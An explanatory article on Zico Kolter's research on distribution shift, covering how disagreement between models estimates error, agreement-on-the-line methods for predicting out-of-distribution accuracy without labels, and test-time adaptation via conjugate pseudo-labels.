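# Zico Kolter's research on distribution shift: agreement-on-the-line and test-time adaptation

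## Distribution shift, and estimating error from how often two models disagree

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data that people later run it on. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, can do well on data like its training data and badly on other data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They took neural networks that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained them further to sort photographs into seven classes. The networks got 2.5% of new photographs wrong and 72% of sketches of the same seven kinds of thing. Random guessing would get about 86% wrong. The new photographs are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training data, and the sketches are out-of-distribution (OOD).

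Zico Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its Machine Learning Department. In September 2026, he was also chairing the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

Between 2021 and 2024, Kolter and his colleagues wrote a series of student-led papers on predicting and reducing the damage from distribution shift. Yiding Jiang and Vaishnavh Nagarajan shared first authorship of the 2021 paper, which estimates error from how often two models disagree. Christina Baek led the 2022 paper on agreement-on-the-line, a linear pattern across many models that helps predict OOD accuracy. Sachin Goyal led the 2022 paper on conjugate pseudo-labels, a way to update a model on unlabelled inputs during use, and the 2023 paper on FLYP, a method for fine-tuning models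 that link images with text. Eungyeup Kim led the 2024 paper that combined agreement-on-the-line with updating models during use.

The direct way to measure a classifier's error on new data is to label a sample by hand and count the mistakes, but this is often too expensive. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, describe the usual situation as one of abundant unlabelled data and expensive labels, and Jiang and colleagues note that privacy can make labels impossible to get. Shifts also tend to happen without warning, so the labels people already have come from data collected before the shift.

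Unlabelled inputs alone can't, in general, reveal a classifier's error. Suppose a classifier sorts a thousand new images into cats and dogs. Its answers could all be right or all be wrong, and although the second case is far-fetched, nothing in the unlabelled images rules it out. The images, the model and its outputs are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on those must also be the same. An estimate of 50% is off by 50 points in either case, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Assuming that the true relation between images and labels has stayed fixed doesn't help much, because the training data may not determine that relation for the new kind of image. Every label-free method therefore relies on some assumption about which shifts occur. Kirsch and Gal cite a 2022 paper by Saurabh Garg and colleagues that examines these limits formally.

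### How often two training runs disagree

A neural-network classifier outputs logits, one raw score for each class. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the correct class. The model's prediction is the class with the highest probability, and the disagreement rate of two models is the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. Anyone who can query both models can compute this rate without labels or access to the weights.

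If two models each get a fraction e of inputs wrong, their disagreement rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 2e. For example, with 1,000 images and e = 0.1, each model makes 100 mistakes. If both give the same wrong answers on the same 100 images, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on separate images, they disagree on 200. So it seems we could learn little about e from the disagreement rate.

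In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal found that when two models of the same type are trained on independently drawn training sets of equal size, their disagreement rate is close to their error rate, e. This held for neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods, over a range of training-set sizes. With only two classes, the disagreement rate is 2e minus twice the share of inputs that both models get wrong. A disagreement rate of e therefore means that each model shares half of its mistakes with the other, and there is no obvious reason why it should be half.

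Their recipe is an awkward way to estimate error, though, because the second model needs a second labelled training set, and someone with that many spare labels can simply test the first model on them.

Jiang and colleagues removed the need for a second training set by training both networks on the same data. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. These networks disagree almost as often as networks with separate training sets, even though they learned from identical examples. The figures below are averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 examples from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

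| What differs between the runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initialization | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.679 | 0.695 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Initialization only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.681 | 0.595 |
| Data order only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.679 | 0.588 |

Disagreement between two models overestimates their error by one or two points when they are trained on different data. Training both on the same data requires fewer labels, but disagreement then underestimates the error by about three points on CIFAR-10 and about nine on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

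Jiang and colleagues also varied the networks' width, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and whether they were trained with altered copies of the images (data augmentation). These choices change the error only mildly, but disagreement still tracked it. On CIFAR-10, over all configurations, disagreement accounted for 98% of the variance in error when the two networks differed only in initialization, and 94% when they differed only in data order. Some of this reflects the difference between networks trained with and without augmentation. Within either group alone, the data-order figure falls to about 73%.

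All of those results are for ID data. For shifted data, the researchers used PACS, the source of the 2.5% error rate on photographs and the 72% error rate on sketches. It contains the same seven classes in four styles: photograph, art, cartoon and sketch. They trained five pairs of networks on each style, using the same examples for both networks in a pair, and tested every pair on all four styles.

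For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was often a good estimate even across styles. Networks that had learned from cartoons got 25.6% of the art images wrong and disagreed on 25.3% of them. But three combinations failed badly:

- From photographs to cartoons, error was 67% and disagreement 21%.
- From photographs to sketches, error was 72% and disagreement 25%.
- From sketches to photographs, error was 52% and disagreement 29%.

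These are also the three highest error rates among the twelve shifted combinations for pretrained networks, so the estimate was dangerously low where the networks did worst. A user who saw 21% disagreement on the cartoons would have had no hint that the model was wrong two times out of three. The estimate failed because the networks often made the same mistakes. With those averages, a pair of networks must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46% of the cartoons. Disagreement was lower than the error in eleven of the twelve combinations.

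Jiang and colleagues had expected pretrained networks to rely on the same features and so disagree too rarely, but the disagreement rate was often closer to the error rate for pretrained networks than for networks that started from random weights. For example, networks trained on cartoons without pretraining got 60% of photographs wrong but disagreed on only 41%.

### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

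Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement is larger than error on many inputs and smaller on many others, and that the differences somehow cancel. This ruled out a simpler explanation they had considered, in which every input is either easy, so that every training run gets it right, or hard, so that every run guesses at random. Disagreement and error would then be equal on each input, at zero on an easy one and (K−1)/K on a hard one with K classes.

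Jiang and colleagues showed that these must cancel if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with confidence q are right a fraction q of the time. The ensemble here is the whole population of networks that the training procedure could produce. Its confidence in class k, for a given input, is the share of training runs that predict k.

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and gather all the inputs on which the ensemble gives class 0 confidence q. Pick two training runs at random. They disagree on such an input if one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, which happens with probability

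q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q).

Now for the error. If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction q of these inputs really belong to class 0, and a random run gets each of them wrong with probability 1−q. The remaining fraction 1−q belong to class 1, and a random run gets each of those wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore

q(1−q) + (1−q)q = 2q(1−q),

the same as the disagreement. Since this holds for every value of q, it holds for the dataset as a whole. Jiang and colleagues call the result the generalization disagreement equality (GDE): the expected disagreement of two training runs equals their expected test error.

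For example, let q = 0.8 and take 100 such images. Two random runs disagree on each image with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Calibration means that 80 of the images belong to class 0 and 20 to class 1. On average, a run gets 16 images in each class wrong, so its error rate is also 0.32. The two rates don't match on any single image, because the error rate is 0.2 for an image from class 0 and 0.8 for one from class 1, while the disagreement rate is 0.32 for both. These differences cancel when averaged over images with the same confidence, so the easy-or-hard story, in which the rates match on every input, is the wrong explanation.

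The equality can fail when the ensemble is overconfident. Suppose q is still 0.8, but only 50 of the 100 images belong to class 0. A run then misclassifies 10 of those 50 and 40 of the other 50, for an error of 0.5. The disagreement rate is still 0.32 because it depends on the predictions and not on the labels.

Nothing in the proof refers to neural networks, to the source of the randomness, or to any resemblance between test data and training data. Calibration on the test data is the only requirement. It is also more than the theorem needs. The proof above uses class-wise calibration, which must hold for each class separately. Jiang and colleagues show that a weaker, class-aggregated condition is enough:

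Σ_k p(Y = k, h_k(X) = q) / Σ_k p(h_k(X) = q) = q for every q,

where Y is the true class and h_k(X) is the ensemble's confidence in class k on input X. In words, pool every pairing of an input with a class to which the ensemble gives confidence q, and require that a fraction q of those pairings be correct. One input can enter the pool more than once, for instance if two classes each get 0.5. Overconfidence about cats can now offset underconfidence about dogs, and in the experiments the pooled version did hold more smoothly than the class-by-class one.

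Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated, so the paper also bounds the gap between expected disagreement and expected error. The bound is the class-aggregated calibration error, which is the distance between each confidence q and the fraction of correct pairings at that confidence, weighted by how often q occurs and summed over all q. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error was 0.044 for runs with different data and initialization, against an actual gap of 0.012, and 0.098 for runs with different initialization only, against a gap of 0.030. The bound is larger where the gap is larger, but in both cases it is more than three times the gap. Under a severe shift it becomes useless. For pretrained networks that went from photographs to cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, but two rates between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

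Calibration implies that disagreement matches error, but the two can also match on a dataset where the ensemble is miscalibrated. Jiang and colleagues construct an ensemble that gives class 0 a confidence of 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, which makes the disagreement rate 0.25. If class 0 turns up 25% of the time in the first half and never in the second, the ensemble is miscalibrated on both halves, but its error is also 0.25.

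Kirsch and Gal at Oxford later shortened the proof to a few lines by restating it in ordinary probability. The expected disagreement, they point out, is the error rate the ensemble would have if the true labels followed its predicted probabilities. Calibration more or less means that the labels do follow those probabilities, which makes the theorem less surprising. The theory also doesn't depend on disagreement in particular, since one could estimate a calibrated ensemble's accuracy equally well by averaging its confidence in its top predictions.

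### What calibration does not explain

The theorem is about expectations over many training runs, but in the experiments a single pair of networks was usually enough to estimate the error. This is surprising because an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.42, about ten times that of an ensemble of 100. One pair can work only if different pairs disagree at similar rates, and the standard deviation of disagreement was only about 0.02.

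Jiang and colleagues partly explain why. Suppose that no two runs disagree on more than κ times the sum of their errors, for some κ between 1/2 and 1. Then, if the GDE holds, the variance of the disagreement rate is at most 2κ² times the variance of the error plus (4κ²−1) times the square of the mean error. At κ = 1/2, the last term is zero and disagreement hardly varies. At κ = 1, the only value that holds without further assumptions, that term is three times the squared mean error, and the bound is too loose to be useful. The measured variances suggest a κ somewhere in between, but Jiang and colleagues do not derive it.

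How many pairs of models are enough also depends on the purpose. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, averaging over four pairs instead of one barely improved the correlation between disagreement and error, so one pair is enough for ranking configurations. Averaging helped much more with estimating the error rate itself, reducing the average relative deviation from 11% to 3%.

Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that calibration deteriorates when models disagree a lot, which is when a user would most like to rely on the theorem. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on CINIC-10, which introduces a shift by adding shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They measured calibration error as they admitted inputs with more and more disagreement. Three measures of calibration error all rose with disagreement, even on the CIFAR-10 test images, and all were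 higher overall on CINIC-10. Experiments with ImageNet and PACS showed the same pattern.

Checking whether calibration has decayed on a new dataset requires labels for that dataset, and a user who has those labels can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular.

Jiang and colleagues accept this. They write in the published paper that they do not know when to expect good calibration, and that having to check it with labelled test data would "defeat the purpose" of the method. They added this caveat after reading a preprint of Kirsch and Gal's note. They think calibration can probably be assumed on ID data, which is reasonable, but a held-out labelled test set is also easiest to get for ID data.

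The objection seems decisive against treating the theorem as a guarantee under shift. It is much weaker against the empirical regularity, partly because of Kirsch and Gal's own plots. As they included inputs with more disagreement, calibration kept getting worse, but the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. They concluded that the calibration measures do not explain this behaviour. Disagreement evidently carries some information about error that does not depend on good calibration, and agreement-on-the-line, which Baek, Kolter and their colleagues reported in 2022, does not require calibration.

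## Agreement-on-the-line: predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels

Agreement-on-the-line grew out of an earlier discovery about accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of images collected in much the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in OOD accuracy across the 1,060 models tested. Training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its hyperparameters moved it along the line but not off it.

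This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line, and it doesn't always hold. On Camelyon17, a dataset of breast tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Anyone who knows the line can predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But finding the line requires the OOD accuracies of several models, and measuring those requires labels, which are usually missing. Without labels, it's also impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a new shift has a strong linear trend, as CIFAR-10.2 does, or lacks one, as Camelyon17 does.

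The lines are straightest after probit scaling, which applies the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, Φ⁻¹, to each accuracy. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so on an ordinary scale a linear trend can only hold over a limited range. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A rise from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 51%.

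### The agreement line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, drew the same kind of plot for agreement. Each point now stands for a pair of networks, with their agreement on ID inputs on one axis and their agreement on OOD inputs on the other. Nobody needs OOD labels to draw it. The group, which included Kolter, tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks and reported three properties:

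- Where ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation (R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement do too.
- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
- Where the relation for accuracy is weak (R² of at most 0.75), the relation for agreement is also weak.

The second property makes the method possible, and it is the strangest of the three. Calibration can explain why the agreement of two training runs equals their accuracy, but here agreement and accuracy usually differ. The pairs include networks with different architectures, and even snapshots of one network at different points in its training. The linear relation carries over from ID to OOD data whether or not agreement equals accuracy on either.

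Agreement-on-the-line also seemed to be specific to neural networks. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, logistic regression, random forests, nearest neighbours and several other kinds of model fell on the same accuracy line as the networks. But when Baek and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models from the same family, only the networks' agreement line matched the accuracy line. Random-features models came close on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

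### From the line to an estimate

ALine-S, the simpler of the group's two algorithms, needs a collection of models, labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data. It has four steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on the labelled data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID inputs and on the OOD inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreements and fit a line, Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
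4. Use the same a and b for accuracy, so that the estimated OOD accuracy is Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

On CIFAR-10.1, another close imitation of CIFAR-10, the published agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.282. Multiplying by 0.857 and subtracting 0.205 gives 0.893, which corresponds to an accuracy of 81.4%. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 80.6%, so the estimate made without labels is less than a percentage point too high.

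ALine-S gives every model with 90% ID accuracy the same estimate, however that model behaves on the OOD inputs. ALine-D also uses each model's own OOD agreements. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, the intercept cancels, and for any two models h and h′

½[Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}.

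The term in curly brackets is the gap between accuracy and agreement on ID data, where labels exist. ALine-D multiplies this gap by the slope and adds the result to the OOD agreement.

Suppose two networks each have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 92% of ID inputs, but on only 82% of CIFAR-10.1. The agreement line predicts about 84% agreement on CIFAR-10.1. The right-hand side of the ALine-D equation is 0.810, which gives the pair a typical OOD accuracy of about 79.1%, compared with the 81.4% that ALine-S would give both networks. The ALine-D estimate is lower because the pair disagrees more than the agreement line predicts.

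One pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, so it can't determine either model's accuracy. Three models give three pairs and so three equations, just enough to solve for their three accuracies. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 equations for n unknowns, and ALine-D finds the best fit by least squares.

Assembling the collection of models can take little compute. Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to snapshots from a single training run and got an average error of 2.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, about twice the error with independently trained networks. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, just three independent models gave an error of about 2.5 points.

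### How good the estimates are

The table gives the mean absolute error of each method in percentage points. Three of the alternatives rely on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction. Average confidence uses the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy. DOC-Feat starts from ID accuracy and adjusts it by the change in average confidence between the two datasets. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) picks a threshold so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the ID accuracy, then reports the share of OOD inputs above it. Raw agreement uses the OOD agreement of two models as their estimated accuracy.

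| Shift | ALine-S | ALine-D | Raw agreement | Average confidence | DOC-Feat | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 | 66.2 | 11.50 | 1.14 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.57 | 5.94 | 5.49 | 1.31 |
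| CIFAR-10, saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | 4.14 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 8.69 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 12.12 |

ALine-D is best or tied for best on seven of the ten shifts. It works about as well on weak models as on strong ones, while ATC tends to fail on models with low OOD accuracy.

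The results are a little worse than the paper's summary of them, though. Baek and colleagues write that the error is at most 2% on datasets where agreement-on-the-line holds. It is only slightly higher on ImageNetV2, at 2.06%, but it reaches 3.93% on CIFAR-10.2. They also write that ALine-D beats earlier methods even where the linear relation is weak. This is true on Camelyon17, but on iWildCam average confidence has an error of 4.46%, compared with 4.95% for ALine-D.

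CIFAR-10.2 is the more instructive failure. To test whether the two slopes match, the group drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models and computed the difference between the slopes in each. On CIFAR-10.2, 95% of the differences lay between −0.120 and −0.030, so the slopes differ significantly. On the other five shifts in the test, the 95% interval included zero. This is fairly weak evidence that the slopes are equal, because estimates of a slope from ten models are imprecise. On ImageNetV2, for example, the interval ran from −0.072 to 0.061.

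The published fits also suggest that ALine-S tends to overestimate accuracy on shifted data, because on all six of these shifts the agreement line lies above the accuracy line for any ID accuracy over about 62%. The overestimate is slight on CIFAR-10.1 and larger on CIFAR-10.2, where a network with 90% ID accuracy would get an estimate of 80.2% when the accuracy line gives 75.7%.

### What unlabelled data can and can't confirm

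Unlike confidence-based methods, ALine lets users check when it will work, which Baek and colleagues present as an advantage. If the agreements don't lie on a line, the user knows not to trust the estimate.

The check is useful, but it tests only whether agreement is linear. The method also assumes that the agreement line matches the accuracy line, which can't be checked without labels. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R² of 0.996, so the shift would easily pass the check, but the estimates were off by almost four points.

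No check on the same data could close this gap, because unlabelled inputs alone can't reveal a classifier's error. The match between the lines is therefore an empirical pattern in the shifts people have studied, and a user has to assume that a new shift will resemble them.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, proved part of the match in a simple case. They studied random-features regression, in which the first layer of a two-layer network stays at its random starting values and only the second is fitted, by least squares. The inputs are Gaussian, the shift changes only their covariance, and disagreement is the mean squared difference between two models' outputs. When the network has more features than training examples and the fit has no regularization, OOD disagreement is an exactly linear function of ID disagreement as the width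 varies. The line for prediction error has the same slope, but its intercept can differ.

The result holds when the two models have different random first layers, whether or not they share training data. If they share a first layer and differ only in their training data, the linear relation disappears.

This theory is about regression, so it doesn't carry over directly to classifiers on a probit scale. But if the accuracy line for classifiers sat a distance c below the agreement line, ALine-S would overestimate every model's accuracy by c on the probit scale. ALine-D would have the same problem, because it eliminates the intercept by assuming that accuracy and agreement share it. The estimated accuracies would all be too high, but the ranking of the models wouldn't change.

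Lee and colleagues also ran their models on real images and found that the linearity check can be misleading. On Camelyon17 and on corrupted images from a small version of ImageNet, disagreement was linear but prediction error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which disagreement can't reflect. Baek and colleagues had found no linear agreement on Camelyon17 with ordinary neural networks, so whether the check works can depend on the models as well as the shift.

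The line relating ID and OOD accuracy can also slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, and gave many of the training images wrong labels. Among networks that had memorized the wrong labels completely, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The usual positive relation held when training stopped earlier or when the labels were clean. In a simpler linear model, more training data made OOD accuracy worse if some labels were wrong. In such cases, the model with the best ID accuracy will have some of the worst OOD accuracy. A downward line can also have a high R², so users should at least check the sign of the slope.

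### Foundation models

The 2022 study mostly tested networks trained for tens or hundreds of passes through the training data. People now more often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it lightly or just prompt it. Kolter's group extended the method to such models in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024).

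Agreement-on-the-line may fail for lightly fine-tuned foundation models. If accuracy drops sharply on OOD data, agreement has to drop too for the two lines to match. But copies of one foundation model start from the same weights and change little during light fine-tuning, so they may keep making the same mistakes, which would keep their agreement high.

The group compared three ways to make the copies differ: starting the final layer (the "head") from different random values, shuffling the training data, and training on different random tenths of it. All three gave linear agreement, but only random heads reliably gave a line that matched accuracy. With the other two, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. That position implies that the shift does little harm, which is another error the linearity check would miss.

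For classifiers built on the image-text model CLIP, ALine-D's accuracy estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random heads, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with different subsets. In the earlier work on training runs, by contrast, disagreement came closest to error when the runs had different training data.

Language models were easier to combine. The researchers fine-tuned eleven, from families including GPT-2, OPT and Llama, and found that they fell on a single accuracy line for question answering even though their pretraining data differed. The agreement line matched it. The CLIP results also contradicted one of the 2022 conclusions. The CLIP classifiers were linear models on top of fixed features, so the match isn't specific to neural networks trained from start to finish.

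*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports much lower errors for ALine than for other methods on many shifts. For instance, on product pictures from the OfficeHome dataset, ALine-S had a relative error of 12%, compared with 84% for ATC. But the main comparison leaves out shifts where agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. An appendix covers twelve of these, and ATC beat ALine-D on eleven. On blurred ImageNet pictures, the errors were 16% for ATC and 74% for ALine-D.

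It is fair to exclude these cases, because a user could exclude them too without any labels. But the threshold has to be strict. On blurred CIFAR-100 images agreement had an R² of 0.93, which most people would call a strong correlation, and ALine-D was off by 66%. A sensible policy would be to use ALine when the fit is nearly perfect and ATC otherwise. (Other work from Kolter's group in 2024 found that updating the models on the unlabelled inputs can restore the lines on many such corruptions.)

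The method was unreliable when the group compared different pretrained models without fine-tuning. This is its most important limitation for current language models, since most people use them without fine-tuning.

### Broader tests and shared mistakes

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested agreement-based prediction on a much wider range of shifts. They compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 models, measuring how well each method ranked the models by OOD accuracy. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation was above 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method.

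The method sometimes failed badly. Its rank correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17 and −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so models it ranked higher tended to be worse. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the correlation was 0.162. CelebA and CheXpert both test models on a subgroup for which a shortcut from the training data stops working. In CelebA, most blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test uses blond men. Models that have learned the same shortcut will make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be high even when their accuracy is low. Yu and colleagues identify spurious correlations as a main cause, and found that the failures went away when they formed subgroups without those correlations.

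*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes using a foundation model as an outside source of evidence, on the grounds that earlier methods rely only on the model under evaluation. ALine is a partial exception because it uses a collection of models, but these may not provide much independent evidence if they all learned from the same training data.

Large language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),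 models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement between models may be increasing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports excess agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, although the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor.

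Despite this, agreement between language models can be a good guide to which tasks they do well. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and the rank correlation between their agreement and their accuracy was 0.98. Estimating models' accuracy is harder than ranking them. Two label-free estimators in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) ranked a group of language models almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 10 points and the other by 14. Sometimes agreement doesn't indicate accuracy at all. The models in *NepPlural* (2026), when forced to match Nepali comments about migration to a persona, agreed with one another but often assigned personas to comments that human annotators thought had none.

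Shared mistakes make raw agreement an unreliable estimate of accuracy, because it counts them as correct answers. They are less of a problem for ALine, which uses labelled ID data to measure how far agreement exceeds accuracy and corrects for the difference. The correction works as long as the models' tendency to err together changes under the shift in the way the line predicts. It fails if the models share a misconception that affects their answers on the shifted data but not on the ID data. For a prompted language model, it is often unclear what would count as ID data, since users rarely know what the model was trained on.

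## Test-time adaptation and conjugate pseudo-labels

Agreement-on-the-line estimates how a model performs on shifted data without changing the model. Test-time adaptation (TTA) uses the same unlabelled inputs to update the model during use. The model predicts classes for a batch of inputs, and the software computes a loss from those predictions alone. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the adjusted model handles the next batch.

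An ordinary training loss compares predictions with labels, so TTA needs some other loss. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the entropy of the predictions,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the model's probability for class k. A prediction of (0.8, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.50, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. Minimizing entropy therefore makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. This sounds like a bad idea, but on corrupted images the more confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

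Their method, TENT, changes only the batch-normalization layers. For each feature channel, these layers subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. TENT recomputes the means and standard deviations from each test batch and adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent on the entropy. The scales and shifts are less than 1% of the model's parameters. The rest stay fixed because they are the only record of the training data, and changing them could ruin the model.

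CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are standard tests for TTA that apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to ordinary test images. At the highest severity on CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted model's error was 67.2%. Recomputing the normalization statistics cut it to 42.6%, and TENT cut it to 37.3%, so most of the gain came from the statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. On one hard shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers in street photographs, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

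### Learning the loss

Later researchers proposed many alternatives to entropy, mostly on intuition. Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, a group that included Kolter, looked for the best loss by experiment. They replaced the loss with a small neural network that takes a classifier's logits and returns a number, and trained it in two alternating steps:

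1. Update the classifier on a batch of corrupted images, using the current learned loss.
2. Measure the updated classifier's error on labelled corrupted images, and adjust the learned loss so that the next update will work better.

This approach, called meta-learning, needs labels from the shifted data, so the researchers used it to study losses and did not propose it as a test-time adaptation method.

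The researchers trained the loss on four kinds of corruption and tested it on 15 others from CIFAR-10-C, where it gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for TENT. The network that computed the loss could have represented a very complicated function, but when they varied one logit, the plotted loss looked like entropy with a temperature, α·H(softmax(h/T)). Dividing the logits h by a temperature T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. With T = 2, for example, (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.67, 0.33). A plot along one logit is weak evidence about a function of ten, but adapting the classifier with the fitted formula instead gave almost the same error, 12.32%.

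The learned loss kept the same shape across architectures, datasets, corruptions and choices of supervised loss in step 2. Its shape changed only with the loss used to train the classifier. For a classifier trained on squared loss, the learned loss was close to a negative quadratic, and it beat entropy by 13.48% to 14.57%.

### Why the training loss matters

Many training losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − y·h,

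where y is the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ_j exp(h_j). For squared loss, ½‖h − y‖², it is f(h) = ½‖h‖², apart from a term that doesn't depend on h.

A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Suppose, then, that training has found the h that minimizes f(h) − y·h for each example. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so y = ∇f(h), and the label can be read off from the output. Substituting this into the training loss gives a loss without labels:

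f(h) − ∇f(h)·h.

The method is named after the convex conjugate of f, defined as f*(y) = max_h {y·h − f(h)}. The label-free loss equals −f*(∇f(h)).

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the softmax output p. Since log p_k = h_k − log Σ_j exp(h_j), the label-free loss is

log Σ_j exp(h_j) − Σ_k p_k h_k = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

which is the entropy that TENT minimizes. For squared loss, ∇f(h) = h, and the label-free loss is ½‖h‖² − ‖h‖² = −½‖h‖², a negative quadratic. Apart from the temperature, these are the two shapes that meta-learning found.

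The label-free loss is also the original training loss with ∇f(h) in place of the true label. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces for its own training, and Goyal and colleagues call ∇f(h) the conjugate pseudo-label. Under cross-entropy, a prediction of (0.8, 0.2) is its own pseudo-label. The pseudo-label depends on the model's weights, and when the gradient includes this dependence, each step raises the first logit and lowers the second, so the prediction becomes more confident. If the pseudo-label were held fixed, the gradient would be zero.

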